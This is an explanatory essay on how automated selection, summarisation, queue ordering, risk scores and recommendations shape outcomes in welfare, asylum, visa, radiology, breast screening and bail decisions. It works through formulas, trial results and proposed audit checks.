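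Software will check each application against EU, Europol and Interpol databases, a watchlist and a set of risk profiles. Palmiotto explains that the software will issue the authorisation automatically if there is no hit. If there is a hit, officials in the responsible member state will decide whether to grant it. Norway handles some applications for citizenship and family immigration on the same principle.

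ETIAS is not yet in operation. In August, *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (Euronews, 2026) reported an indefinite delay, and by October *ETIAS* (Rowland, 2026) described a launch before the end of the year as unlikely.

One-sided automation has an obvious attraction for applicants, since software can say yes but only a person can say no. It doesn't take the software out of refusals, though. Nobody can receive a refusal without a flag, so

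$$P(\text{refusal}) = P(\text{flag}) \times P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{flag})$$

Suppose the risk profiles flag 5 percent of applicants from one country and 10 percent from another, and officials refuse a fifth of flagged applicants from each. The overall refusal rates are then 1 percent and 2 percent, and the difference comes entirely from selection. An audit of the officials' decisions would find nothing wrong because they treated both groups identically.

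DWP's advances model fits the same pattern. The department's record of the tool describes "no automated decision making by the model", but it also compares waiting times for referred requests and requests "that are approved automatically". Because an automatic approval is also a decision, paying an unflagged request appears on a pipeline map as full automation of decision selection and action implementation, even though a person is involved whenever a request is declined.

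### The defence that selection only directs staff

Institutions usually defend selection tools by pointing out that they have few staff and must choose where to send them. Until 2020, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used a tool that sorted visa applicants by risk. It defended the tool in this way, saying it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them".

There is a good deal to this. An agency that could check only 500 of the 10,000 claims above, and picked them at random, would expect to find 10 wrongful claims instead of 120. It would also bother 490 honest claimants instead of 380. DWP's own alternative was worse still. Before it used the model and other data-driven controls, it required every Universal Credit claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment before receiving an advance. Now most don't have to, and for genuine requests that the model refers, the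 median delay is one day. (Half of those people wait at least that long, and an advance is for people who need money quickly, so the longest waits matter more than the median.)

The defence leaves out the harm to people whom reviewers clear, like the couples who satisfied the marriage investigators. A day's wait for an advance is a minor harm, and DWP's case holds up fairly well, except that the delays fall unevenly. The Dutch families suffered far more, and it would have been no comfort to them that the model only allocated officials' time. Whether the argument is sound for a given pipeline therefore depends on what happens to a person between the flag and the outcome.

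The defence also affects how institutions answer questions. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals officials upheld, and how the rates varied between protected groups. DWP replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures. Presumably DWP doesn't count a check on an advance request as a fraud investigation of a claim.

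Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose existing claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. That assurance covers decisions made after a review begins, but not the choice of whom to review.

### Summaries that replace the file

Filtering is harder to spot than selection because the reviewer does examine the case. For example, the Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a large language model to condense asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, for the official who will decide the claim. Suppose an applicant describes one arrest on page 4 and another on page 31, and the summary includes only the first. An official who relies on the summary may conclude that the account is thin and see no sign that anything is missing.

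The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week pilots in 2024, with 334 logged cases in the group that used the tool and 95 in a comparison group. Officials with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32 percent) faster. The Home Office checked a sample of decisions, found similar quality in both groups, and concluded that the tool had neither improved nor harmed quality.

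That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because technical specialists read every summary before officials did and removed the 9 percent they found inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore didn't test how officials decide when they receive a bad summary, which is the main question.

The Home Office also reports that none of the 11 officials it interviewed felt that a summary had influenced their decision. They may well be right, but people can't notice the effect of a fact they never saw. In a separate survey, six of the 26 respondents (23 percent) were not fully confident in the summaries.

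The summaries probably replaced some of the officials' reading, although according to the evaluation the tool does not "replace any part of the decision-making process". If the 23 minutes saved is 32 percent, officials spent about 72 minutes on the transcripts without summaries and about 49 with them. Quicker navigation may explain some of the difference, but the summaries gave no references to the transcript, and some officials complained that this limited the time they saved. In the four-stage model, replacing reading with summaries automates information acquisition, and also information analysis, because the tool has to infer what matters.

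The tool is now in use, and Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, date its rollout to April 2026. They report that officials don't have to check summaries against the transcript, that applicants aren't told that the Home Office used AI in their case, and that the only oversight mechanism is an inbox for feedback. Alsherif works for the Open Rights Group, which campaigns against the tool, but the point about the inbox is hard to dispute. The inbox can collect only the errors that officials notice, and they are least likely to notice omissions.

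The group had earlier warned in *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) that errors are more likely when the speaker's first language isn't English, as is the case for many asylum seekers. The pilot was too small to test how outcomes varied with all such characteristics.

When asked about monitoring, the minister responsible, Alex Norris, replied that officials cannot use the tool to decide a claim and that it is "an aid to case working" (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). This is the allocation defence again, applied to information instead of cases. A better language model would presumably leave out less than GPT-4o, which Alsherif and Deen say the tool uses, but the official would still be unable to tell from the summary what was missing.

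The Home Office's other asylum tool, which searches policy documents about applicants' home countries, is better designed because it gives references and officials need to open the full document before they can use it in a decision. It also saved more time in its pilot, 37 minutes per case, so giving references doesn't necessarily prevent an institution from saving time.

### Checks from outside the file

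For case selection, the most useful check is a random sample of unselected cases, large enough for the question being asked. Reviewers should receive these cases unlabelled and mixed with flagged ones, as at DWP, because reviewers who know a case is a routine control may examine it less carefully. The institution should publish how many cases it sampled, how many errors it found, and what share of all cases the tool flags, so that outsiders can estimate recall. If a check would delay an urgent payment or approval, reviewers can do it afterwards.

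To find decisions made by filtering, the institution needs a log that lists, at a minimum, the documents in each case, the ones the screen displayed and the ones the reviewer opened. The log should also keep the exact text of any AI summary, since running the model again may produce a different one. An auditor can then look for refusals in which the deciding fact was in a document the reviewer never opened.

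Reviewers also need the source file, with a reference from each statement in a summary to the passage it came from. These references help reviewers find wrong statements, but not omissions. To measure omissions, the institution can have experienced staff list the important facts in a set of transcripts before the tool summarises them, then count how many the summaries leave out. It can also give the same cases to two officials, one with the summary and one with only the transcript, and compare their decisions.

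Access to the file helps little if officials don't have time to read it. If managers set targets on the assumption that a case takes 49 minutes, officials won't spend 72 minutes on the cases that need it. Showing the applicant the summary before the decision would take less of the officials' time, and the applicant is the person most likely to notice that the second arrest is missing.

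## How to tell when queue order or level of scrutiny decides the outcome

The four-stage model classes a priority list as information acquisition because the list removes nothing. This makes sense in an air traffic control room, where the controller gets to every aircraft within minutes. But an institution may take months to reach the bottom of its list, or never reach it, so a case's position on the list can decide its outcome without anyone judging it.

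Queue order or level of scrutiny can decide the outcome when staff run out of time before the list ends, the wait itself does harm, a deadline passes, or a case's rank changes how hard the reviewer looks at it. If none of these applies, a priority list only organises the work.

### When staff never reach the end of the list

Suppose a regulator receives 2,000 complaints a year and has the staff to examine 500. Software ranks the complaints by likely seriousness, and staff work down the list until they have examined 500. The effect on complainants is the same as if the software had picked those 500 and withheld the rest, even though nobody set a threshold or hid a file. A pipeline map should therefore show the ranking as decision selection for the decision to examine a complaint.

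The cut-off can move without any change to the software. If staff examine the top 500 complaints and a fifth of the staff leave, complaints ranked 401 to 500 go unexamined, even though their scores haven't changed. The threshold isn't in the code, so an analyst should ask for the rank of the last case that staff opened. A recruiter creates the same kind of cut-off by reading down a ranked list of applicants until the interview slots are full.

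Complaints normally arrive all year, which makes the problem harder to see. If the regulator receives about 40 complaints a week and examines ten, a low-ranked complaint stays on the list while newer, higher-ranked ones overtake it. The regulator never rejects it and can keep calling it "pending". If the regulator examined complaints in order of arrival, the wait would be long and growing, but it would eventually examine this one.

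A deadline can lead an agency to refuse the claimants it suspects least. In the invented housing benefits agency, software refused 140 claims that officers hadn't decided within 28 days. If officers start with the highest risk scores, the claims that miss the deadline will mostly be the ones with the lowest scores.

### What a place in the queue costs

Order also matters when staff can handle every case, because some cases still have to wait. For example, a radiologist can read an average of 10 scans per hour, and an average of 9 arrive. Both arrivals and reading times vary at random (arrivals follow a Poisson process and reading times an exponential distribution). If the radiologist reads the scans in order of arrival, the average wait is 54 minutes. The wait is this long even though the radiologist is idle 10 percent of the time, because scans arrive in clumps and the radiologist can't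 use idle time to read scans that haven't arrived yet.

Now suppose software flags 20 percent of scans as urgent. The radiologist reads flagged scans before unflagged ones but finishes any scan already open, which makes this a non-preemptive priority queue. Let $\rho = 0.9$ be the share of time the radiologist is busy, with $\rho_1 = 0.18$ spent on flagged scans and $\rho_2 = 0.72$ on the rest.

Any new scan first has to wait for the open one. The radiologist is busy 90 percent of the time, and an open scan needs another 6 minutes on average, because with exponential reading times it makes no difference how long it has been open. This part of the wait is therefore $W_0 = 0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$ minutes. A flagged scan also waits for the flagged scans ahead of it. Their average number is their arrival rate times their average wait $W_1$, so reading them takes $\rho_1 W_1$:

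$$W_1 = W_0 + \rho_1 W_1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad W_1 = \frac{W_0}{1-\rho_1} = \frac{5.4}{0.82} \approx 6.6$$

An unflagged scan waits for the open scan, for every scan ahead of it, and for the flagged scans that arrive later and overtake it:

$$W_2 = W_0 + \rho_1 W_1 + \rho_2 W_2 + \rho_1 W_2$$

The first two terms on the right add up to $W_1$, so

$$W_2 = \frac{W_1}{1-\rho} = \frac{6.6}{0.1} \approx 66$$

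Triage cuts the wait for flagged scans from 54 minutes to about 7 and raises it to about 66 for the rest. The average over all scans is still 54 minutes because nobody is reading any faster.

These numbers depend heavily on how busy the radiologist is. With the same 20 percent flagged, the average waits in minutes are as follows.

| Scans arriving per hour | Order of arrival | Flagged | Unflagged |
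|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| 9 | 54 | 7 | 66 |
| 9.5 | 114 | 7 | 141 |

Flagged scans wait about as long at 9.5 arrivals an hour as at 9, but the wait for unflagged scans doubles. A hospital that tracked only its flagged scans would miss this increase.

The software will also miss some urgent scans. If it flags 90 percent of urgent scans, their average wait falls from 54 minutes to 12.5. But the missed 10 percent wait 66 minutes, which is 59 minutes longer than if the software had flagged them and 12 minutes longer than without the software. These missed scans account for more than half of urgent patients' total waiting time.

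In some conditions, a delay of minutes can change the outcome. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, cite a meta-analysis in which every 15 minutes of earlier treatment left 3.9 percent of stroke patients with less disability. If the effect is proportional, a 12-minute delay would leave about 3 in every 100 patients whose strokes were missed with more disability than they would otherwise have had.

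Thompson and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration modelled a radiologist who drops the open scan as soon as a flagged one arrives, an assumption built into many of these products. In one of their examples, a reading takes 10 minutes on average, a tenth of patients have the disease, and the software catches 95 percent of those cases. When the radiologist is busy 80 percent of the time, the software shortens the wait for patients with the disease by about 36 minutes. The reduction is only a few minutes in a quiet clinic. It is also smaller when there is a second radiologist or when the software flags too many scans, because if every scan is flagged, they are again read in order of arrival.

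The model covers a single disease. A patient with some other emergency, which the software doesn't look for, waits with the unflagged.

### Why a faster queue may change nothing

Measurements in hospitals have been less encouraging than the model. Cody Savage and colleagues tested software that flags brain bleeds, using nearly 10,000 head scans from 2021 at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*. Reports on scans that showed a bleed took an average of 147.1 minutes without the software and 149.9 with it, according to Enesco's *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?*.

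One possible reason is that hospitals already read their most urgent scans first. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* compared how long flagged and unflagged head scans waited at an academic medical centre before a radiologist opened them. In the emergency department, median waits were already short, at 14 minutes for flagged scans and 16 for unflagged ones, so flagging could save little time. For outpatients, the median was 35 minutes for flagged scans and 326 for unflagged ones. For inpatients, 41 percent of whose scans were flagged, the median was 298 minutes for both groups, although the mean was somewhat shorter for flagged scans.

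The outpatient result probably overstates the benefit, and it includes only 39 flagged scans. In the queue above, flagged scans wait 59 minutes less than unflagged ones but only 47 minutes less than they would without triage, because triage makes the unflagged scans wait longer.

A much larger trial, LungIMPACT, avoided this problem. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes how five English hospital trusts used AI on 93,326 chest X-rays requested by primary care. Radiologists could see the AI's findings on every image, but the software moved suspicious images up the queue only on randomly chosen days. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of queue order separately from any other effect of the software.

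On priority days, the median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34, but the later steps were no faster. Among patients who had a CT scan within two weeks, the median wait for the scan was 8 days both with and without prioritisation. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, and the data are compatible with diagnosis being anywhere from 17 percent faster to 16 percent slower.

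The explanation seems to be that prioritisation saved only 13 hours in a six-week process. Woznitza and colleagues suggest that the hospitals lacked the capacity to report X-rays immediately and organise the next tests. If so, an earlier report mostly moved patients into the next queue sooner. National guidance recommends a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray. In the trial, 241 CT scans took place within that time in the priority group and 236 in the other group.

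An earlier and much smaller trial, *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022), changed more than the queue order. Radiographers reported on X-rays immediately and could send patients straight to a same-day CT scan. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. The size of that gain is uncertain because the trial included only 49 cancers, but it is plausible that removing two waits helps more than shortening one.

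LungIMPACT also suggests that the reader's conclusion matters more than how soon the X-ray is read. Among patients with lung cancer, the median time to diagnosis was 38 days when both the AI and the reader had called the X-ray abnormal, and 106 days when only the AI had. This comparison was exploratory, and the 53 cancers in the second group may have been harder to see, but the difference is far larger than any gain from moving X-rays up the queue.

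To find out whether queue order decides the outcome, an analyst has to time every step leading to it, including those without software. Woznitza and colleagues knew of only one other randomised trial of X-ray prioritisation, then under way in Glasgow, so their result may not apply to hospitals with spare CT capacity.

### One reader or two

Software can also change how much scrutiny each case gets. In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial, with about 106,000 women, compared this with a system in which AI scored each examination's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

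*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 percent of examinations got a single reader. At that rate, examinations of 100 women need 110 readings instead of the 200 needed if two people read each one, a reduction of 45 percent. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a measured reduction of 44 percent.

Women with low scores may lose the second chance of having a cancer found. The best test of this is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening has missed them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results, which were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (82 cases) and 1.76 without (93 cases).

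That difference could be chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was at most 20 percent worse, and it did. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent, and false alarms were equally common in both groups. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

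These results are good, but they combine the effect of single reading with that of the AI's marks on suspicious areas of the images, which may have helped radiologists find more cancers. The same totals could occur if single reading missed some cancers while the marks led radiologists to a larger number of others. Giving a random sample of low-scoring examinations a second reader would separate the two effects.

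Even so, a specialist looked at the mammogram of every woman with a low score and could call her back, so the score did not decide that she was healthy. The researchers also followed both groups for two years to count the cancers that screening had missed.

### Red, amber and green visa applications

The British visa tool, which the Home Office defended as only allocating applications, also determined how much scrutiny each one received. From 2015, it used a series of yes-or-no questions to rate applicants green, amber or red. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017) gave officers' daily targets and the results. The figures below are for visit visas in Croydon, with the targets converted into minutes based on a working day of seven and a half hours.

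| Rating | Applications, January and February 2017 | Target per officer per day | Minutes per application | Visas issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 75 | 6 | 96% |
| Amber | 3,662 | 35 | 13 | 81% |
| Red | 6,421 | 25 | 18 | 49% |

The gap between green and red in the last column does not by itself show that the rating influenced decisions, because a tool that recognised weak applications accurately and influenced nobody would produce the same gap. Foxglove, the legal non-profit that challenged the tool for a migrants' rights group, treated the gap as evidence of confirmation bias, a tendency to favour evidence that agrees with the rating. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) reports Foxglove's argument and adds that Foxglove cited Bolt as stating that the tool had become a "de facto decision-making tool". Bolt's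 report actually described this as a risk.

His figures for people applying to settle in Britain also complicate the claim. Croydon approved 72 percent of the red settlement applications but only 62.5 percent of the amber ones, so officers can't simply have been following the colours.

The office's working rules are better evidence against the Home Office. Managers had to check refusals of green applications and approvals of red ones, but not decisions that agreed with the colour. According to UK Human Rights Blog, an officer who wanted to approve a red application also had to justify it to someone more senior. Officers with a daily target therefore had a reason to agree with the rating, and if the rating was wrong, the mistake was unlikely to be caught. In those two months, officers went against the colour more than 3,600 times, and Croydon had five managers to check these decisions.

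Bolt also noticed that when his inspectors disputed decisions, managers appeared to use the rating to justify them. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the rating only allocated work.

The ratings could also reinforce themselves, as with the hypothetical tool that kept flagging private tenants. Applicants of listed nationalities automatically got a red rating, and visa refusals were among the "adverse events" that could put a nationality on the list.

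The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before the case reached a hearing. It denied that the tool was discriminatory, and no court ruled on whether allocating applications had amounted to deciding them. *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023) explains that the replacement at first checked applicants against four criteria, such as whether the trip would cost more than a tenth of their annual income. Applicants who met at least three went to a junior official and the others to a more senior one. In October 2021 the Home Office brought back a list of nationalities for possible extra checks.

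Neal found that, overall, officials were deciding applications on their merits. But complex applications took longer, and the Home Office did too little to monitor whether the routing worked.

The visa tool and the mammography trial both used a risk rating to ration experts' time, but extra scrutiny has different effects in the two settings. A second radiologist may find a cancer early enough to treat it, so the risk falls on women with low scores. Extra checks on a visa application mostly give an officer more chances to find a reason for refusal, so the risk there falls on applicants with high scores. The map of a pipeline should record whether extra scrutiny helps or hurts the people who receive it, because that determines which group's outcomes an auditor needs to check first.

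### Checks on order and scrutiny

The most direct check is to compare similar cases that got different ranks. Croydon had an ideal chance to do this. Staff told Bolt's inspectors that someone had once temporarily deleted a question from the tool, and some applications that would normally have been green came out amber. Officers usually refused about 4 percent of green applications and 19 percent of amber ones. If they had refused well over 4 percent of the mislabelled applications, the rating or the extra checks must have been responsible, because the applicants were the same kind of people as before. Bolt doesn't report the outcomes of those applications.

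When software ranks cases by score, an auditor can compare outcomes for cases just above and just below the score at which treatment changes. A difference could come from bias or from closer scrutiny uncovering real problems. To find out which, an experienced official who can't see the scores should review samples of both refusals and approvals.

Institutions can also handle a random sample of cases without the ranking, in order of arrival and with a standard amount of scrutiny. For queues, randomising whole days, as LungIMPACT did, is better because moving one case up moves others down. Days can still affect each other if work carries over. Reports in LungIMPACT typically took more than a day, so flagged images from a priority day may have overtaken images left from the day before, which would exaggerate the 13 hours saved. Randomising by week would reduce this problem.

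Every institution with a priority list should cap waiting times and publish them separately for high-ranked and low-ranked cases, including the longest waits. In the radiologist's queue, for example, any unflagged scan could move to the front after two hours. Flagged scans would then wait somewhat longer, and the hospital has to decide whether to accept that. It probably should if the software misses urgent cases, since a cap limits how long they can go unread.

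A cap can't work for the regulator with 2,000 complaints and 500 examinations, because most of the list would soon be overdue. The regulator can instead examine the top 450 and fill the other 50 places at random from the remaining 1,550. Each of those 1,550 complaints would have only about a 3 percent chance of being examined, and those ranked 451 to 500 would no longer be guaranteed an examination. In return, the regulator would learn something about the complaints it leaves unread.

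## How to tell a score from a recommendation

The British visa tool rated applications green, amber or red, but it never recommended a refusal. Its ratings were risk categories, which fall between a raw score and a recommendation. Whether an output only informs a decision or makes part of it depends on how close it is to a recommendation.

A raw score is a number that estimates a risk or a quality without specifying an action. A risk category is a band, such as low, medium or high, that someone creates by dividing the scores at thresholds. A recommendation names an action to take. Moving from score to category, and from category to recommendation, requires a further choice each time about what matters, as in this example from a criminal court.

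| Output | Example | What someone had to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 15 percent chance of missing a hearing | Which outcome to predict, and over what period |
| Risk category | Moderate risk | Where to cut the score, and what to call the bands |
| Recommendation | Release without bail | Which error is worse, and by how much |

Even the raw score involves value judgements. A tool that predicts arrests, for example, counts people whom the police arrest by mistake and misses crimes that nobody reports. But the later choices more directly affect what happens to the defendant.

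A score belongs to information analysis and a recommendation to decision selection, but a category can belong to either stage. The label "moderate" on a judge's screen only describes the defendant unless a rule specifies what to do with moderate cases, in which case assigning the label also selects the action.

### What a threshold implies about costs

The threshold formula from the air traffic example works for any yes-or-no action based on a probability. With $c$ as the cost of a false alarm (acting when there was no need) and $m$ as the cost of a miss (failing to act when there was), the threshold for acting is

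$$t = \frac{c}{c+m}$$

Someone who knows only the threshold can run the calculation backwards to find how the system weighs the two errors:

$$\frac{m}{c} = \frac{1-t}{t}$$

A threshold of 0.2 treats a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm. If 100 people each have a 20 percent risk, acting on all of them produces about 80 false alarms, and acting on none produces about 20 misses. At the threshold, these two results count as equally bad, so one miss must count as much as four false alarms.

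| Threshold | One miss counts as much as |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 false alarms |
| 10% | 9 false alarms |
| 20% | 4 false alarms |
| 50% | 1 false alarm |
| 80% | A quarter of a false alarm |

Whoever sets the threshold makes part of the decision in every case without seeing any of the cases. The official who signs can still decide differently, but starts from someone else's view of which mistakes to tolerate.

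The calculation only works if the score is a real probability. If only 10 of every 100 people who score "20 percent" miss a hearing, a threshold of 20 percent is really 10 percent and the ratio is 9. The ratio also may not reflect anyone's actual view, since a manager may have picked the threshold to suit staff numbers, as in the benefits example.

The formula also assumes that acting prevents the harm. If it prevents only a fraction $e$ of the misses, the threshold becomes

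$$t = \frac{c}{c+em}$$

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 20 percent when the action always works and 33 percent when it works half the time. An action that never works has a threshold of 100 percent, and would achieve nothing even at that probability.

### The Public Safety Assessment

American courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when deciding what to do with people awaiting trial. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, reports that over 40 counties use it and that its designers derived its weights from a dataset of 750,000 observations. The PSA keeps the score unusually separate from the recommendation, so it is a good example to examine.

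The PSA uses nine factors, including age, pending charges, earlier convictions and missed hearings. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works*, four of them predict failure to appear in court, seven predict a new arrest and five predict a new violent arrest. Each factor adds points according to how strongly it relates to the outcome. The PSA converts the point totals for the first two outcomes into scores from 1 to 6. It converts the total for violence into a scaled score and then into a flag marked present or absent.

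The scaled scores work like categories, since each covers a range of people, and the violence flag is a category with a single threshold. But none of these outputs specifies an action. The actions come from a Release Conditions Matrix, which each local court system has to write for itself. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, the matrix has a grid with one scale along each side. Each box gives a release level, and a second table lists the conditions for each level, such as court date reminders, monthly check-ins or electronic monitoring.

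A local team, usually including judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and police, decides which level goes in each box and what colour the box is. Two counties can therefore give a defendant the same scores, but one sends him home with a text reminder and the other with an electronic tag.

The team has to make these choices before it knows how local defendants behave. In the places where researchers developed and validated the PSA, a score of 1 on each scale corresponded to a success rate of about 90 percent. A county that has just adopted the tool doesn't know its own rate for any score, so it sets the thresholds in its first matrix without local data. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research sensibly tells teams to revise the matrix once they have data, but the first defendants still receive recommendations based on an untested matrix.

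The guide's summary of the research shows why the effect of the action matters as much as the score. Reminders improve court appearance rates by roughly 30 to 50 percent and cost very little. A small $c$ means a low threshold, and the sample matrices accordingly give reminders to everyone. Studies of monitoring have not found that it reduces arrests, except for one that found a benefit only after 180 days. If monitoring prevents no arrests, $e$ is zero, and even a very high arrest score is no reason to order it. (Two studies did find that monitoring helps higher-risk people appear in court, so the appearance score may still be a reason.)

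A matrix can also override the scores. Someone with no criminal record who is charged with serious violence will score very low, yet many jurisdictions tell judges to consider a higher release level anyway. That policy may be reasonable, but it is based on the charge and has little to do with the defendant's predicted behaviour.

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a 30-month randomised trial of the PSA between 2017 and 2019, which Kosuke Imai, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed in several papers. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that a court employee numbered cases in order of arrival, which made it essentially random whether the judge received the assessment. A local framework combined the PSA's three scores with other considerations into one recommendation, which judges could accept, modify or ignore. In every case, judges also had a police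 officer's sworn account of the incident.

The assessment had little overall effect on judges' decisions in the early data. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) later found that it did not make their decisions about cash bail more accurate. Where judges and recommendations differed, the recommendations tended to be harsher. In 20.7 percent of the cases judges decided without the assessment, they released someone on a signature when the framework would have recommended cash bail. The framework's threshold for cash bail seems to have been lower than the judges', although the judges also knew things about each case that the scores left out.

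Cash bail itself was a local choice. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) tells courts the matrix should never include detention or financial conditions. The same scores would have led to different recommendations in a county that followed this rule.

*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) used the Dane County data to look for scoring and recommendation rules with higher expected utility. Calculating expected utility requires putting a number on how bad each outcome is, which a local team can avoid by using a grid of coloured boxes.

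The trial can't show whether a recommendation matters more than a score, because judges received either both or neither. Its small effects may also depend on its design. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulated variations on the trial and found that design choices could change the measured effect on decisions.

### A recommendation added to an existing score

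Kentucky accidentally came much closer to separating the score from the recommendation. Its courts already used a checklist to predict whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. Officers added up the points and told the judge by phone whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not require money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the points and bands stayed the same.

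*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the checklist. A defendant with another case pending (7 points), no settled local address (2), a past misdemeanour conviction (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) has 13 points, so the judge hears a recommendation against money bail. If the same defendant once missed a court date over a criminal traffic violation, the total is 14 and the judge no longer hears that recommendation, even though one point barely changes the prediction.

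The legislature could have put the line elsewhere. About 90 percent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing defendants without money bail in only 32 percent. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching existing practice would have applied to scores below 4 instead of below 14. The state was using the tool to ask judges to be far more lenient than they had been.

Judges partly followed the recommendation. Decisions without money bail rose by about 50 percent among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. To check that the recommendation caused this rise, Albright compared defendants just below 14 points with those just above, before and after the law. This comparison removes the effect of anything that already differed between the two groups.

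The law also required officers to tell judges the risk level, which had previously been optional. If some judges were hearing the level for the first time, part of the effect would come from that information rather than the recommendation. Albright used the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation doesn't change, to estimate that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 percent of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the threshold.

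A second check covered people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges had little need for a tool to identify these defendants as low risk, but lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame. Everyone can see the mistake if a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out how a defendant would have behaved if the judge sets bail the defendant can't pay. McKay reports that Keith White, whom Kentucky police arrested in 2018, spent 83 days in jail because he could not pay $7,500. There is no way to check whether he would have come to court if he had been released.

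In a simplified version of Albright's model, let $p$ be the chance that the defendant misbehaves after release without money bail, and $q$ the chance that money bail leads to detention. The judge expects blame $b$ for a release that goes wrong and $d$ for a detention. Money bail is then the safer choice for the judge when $pb > qd$, that is, when

$$p > \frac{qd}{b}$$

Suppose money bail leads to detention half the time, and a bad release brings five times as much blame as a detention. The judge sets money bail when a defendant's risk is above 10 percent. If the recommendation lets the judge pass half the blame for a bad release to the legislature, that threshold rises to 20 percent. A defendant with a 15 percent risk now goes home without paying, although the prediction is the same and the judge believes it as much as before.

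The study is stronger evidence that the recommendation changed decisions than that blame was the reason. Judges may have followed the recommendation because it was in a statute. They also had to give a reason for departing from it, even if a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. A software vendor's recommendation that isn't in a statute might have less influence.

Effects can also be temporary. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5 percent when a large Texas county introduced a risk assessment policy overnight, but the reduction did not last beyond two months (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025, *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*).

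### A release recommendation removed

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used the Risk Classification Assessment since 2012 to help decide whom to detain. Evans and Koulish (*Manipulating Risk*, 2020) obtained its scoring rules through a freedom of information lawsuit. The tool awards points for danger to the public and for flight risk, labels each total low, medium or high, and looks up the pair of labels in a grid, which contains either a recommendation or a referral to a supervisor.

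ICE changed every part of this over the years. Until January 2014, two recent minor traffic offences earned 4 points for danger, which counted as low. ICE then lowered the threshold for medium danger to 4 points, so people with the same score and a low flight risk were referred to a supervisor for a decision instead of being recommended for release. ICE told its field offices that it expected supervisors to need fewer overrides after the 2014 changes. It had moved the tool towards what staff were already doing, without evidence that the people it relabelled were more dangerous than it had thought.

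The grid changed too. These are four of its nine boxes.

| Danger | Flight risk | From July 2012 | From January 2014 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Supervisor decides | Release | Supervisor decides |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Detain without bond |
| High | Low | Detain, bond possible | Detain, bond possible | Detain without bond |

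In 2015 ICE also began to give 14 flight-risk points to anyone who had entered without authorisation after 1 January 2014, when 9 points were enough for a high rating. Evans and Koulish object that being a priority for enforcement doesn't make recent arrivals likely to abscond. If they are right, the raw score already included enforcement policy, and an auditor who checked only the thresholds and recommendations would miss it.

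On 5 June 2017 ICE removed the release recommendation from its risk assessment tool. The Department of Homeland Security said the change was meant to align the tool with an executive order on immigration enforcement, according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. The tool could then only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. It made referrals two-thirds less often than before and recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

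In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) compared decisions just before and just after the change. Releases, including those on bond, fell from about 10 percent of decisions to about 5 percent. Officers could still order release, but their supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did.

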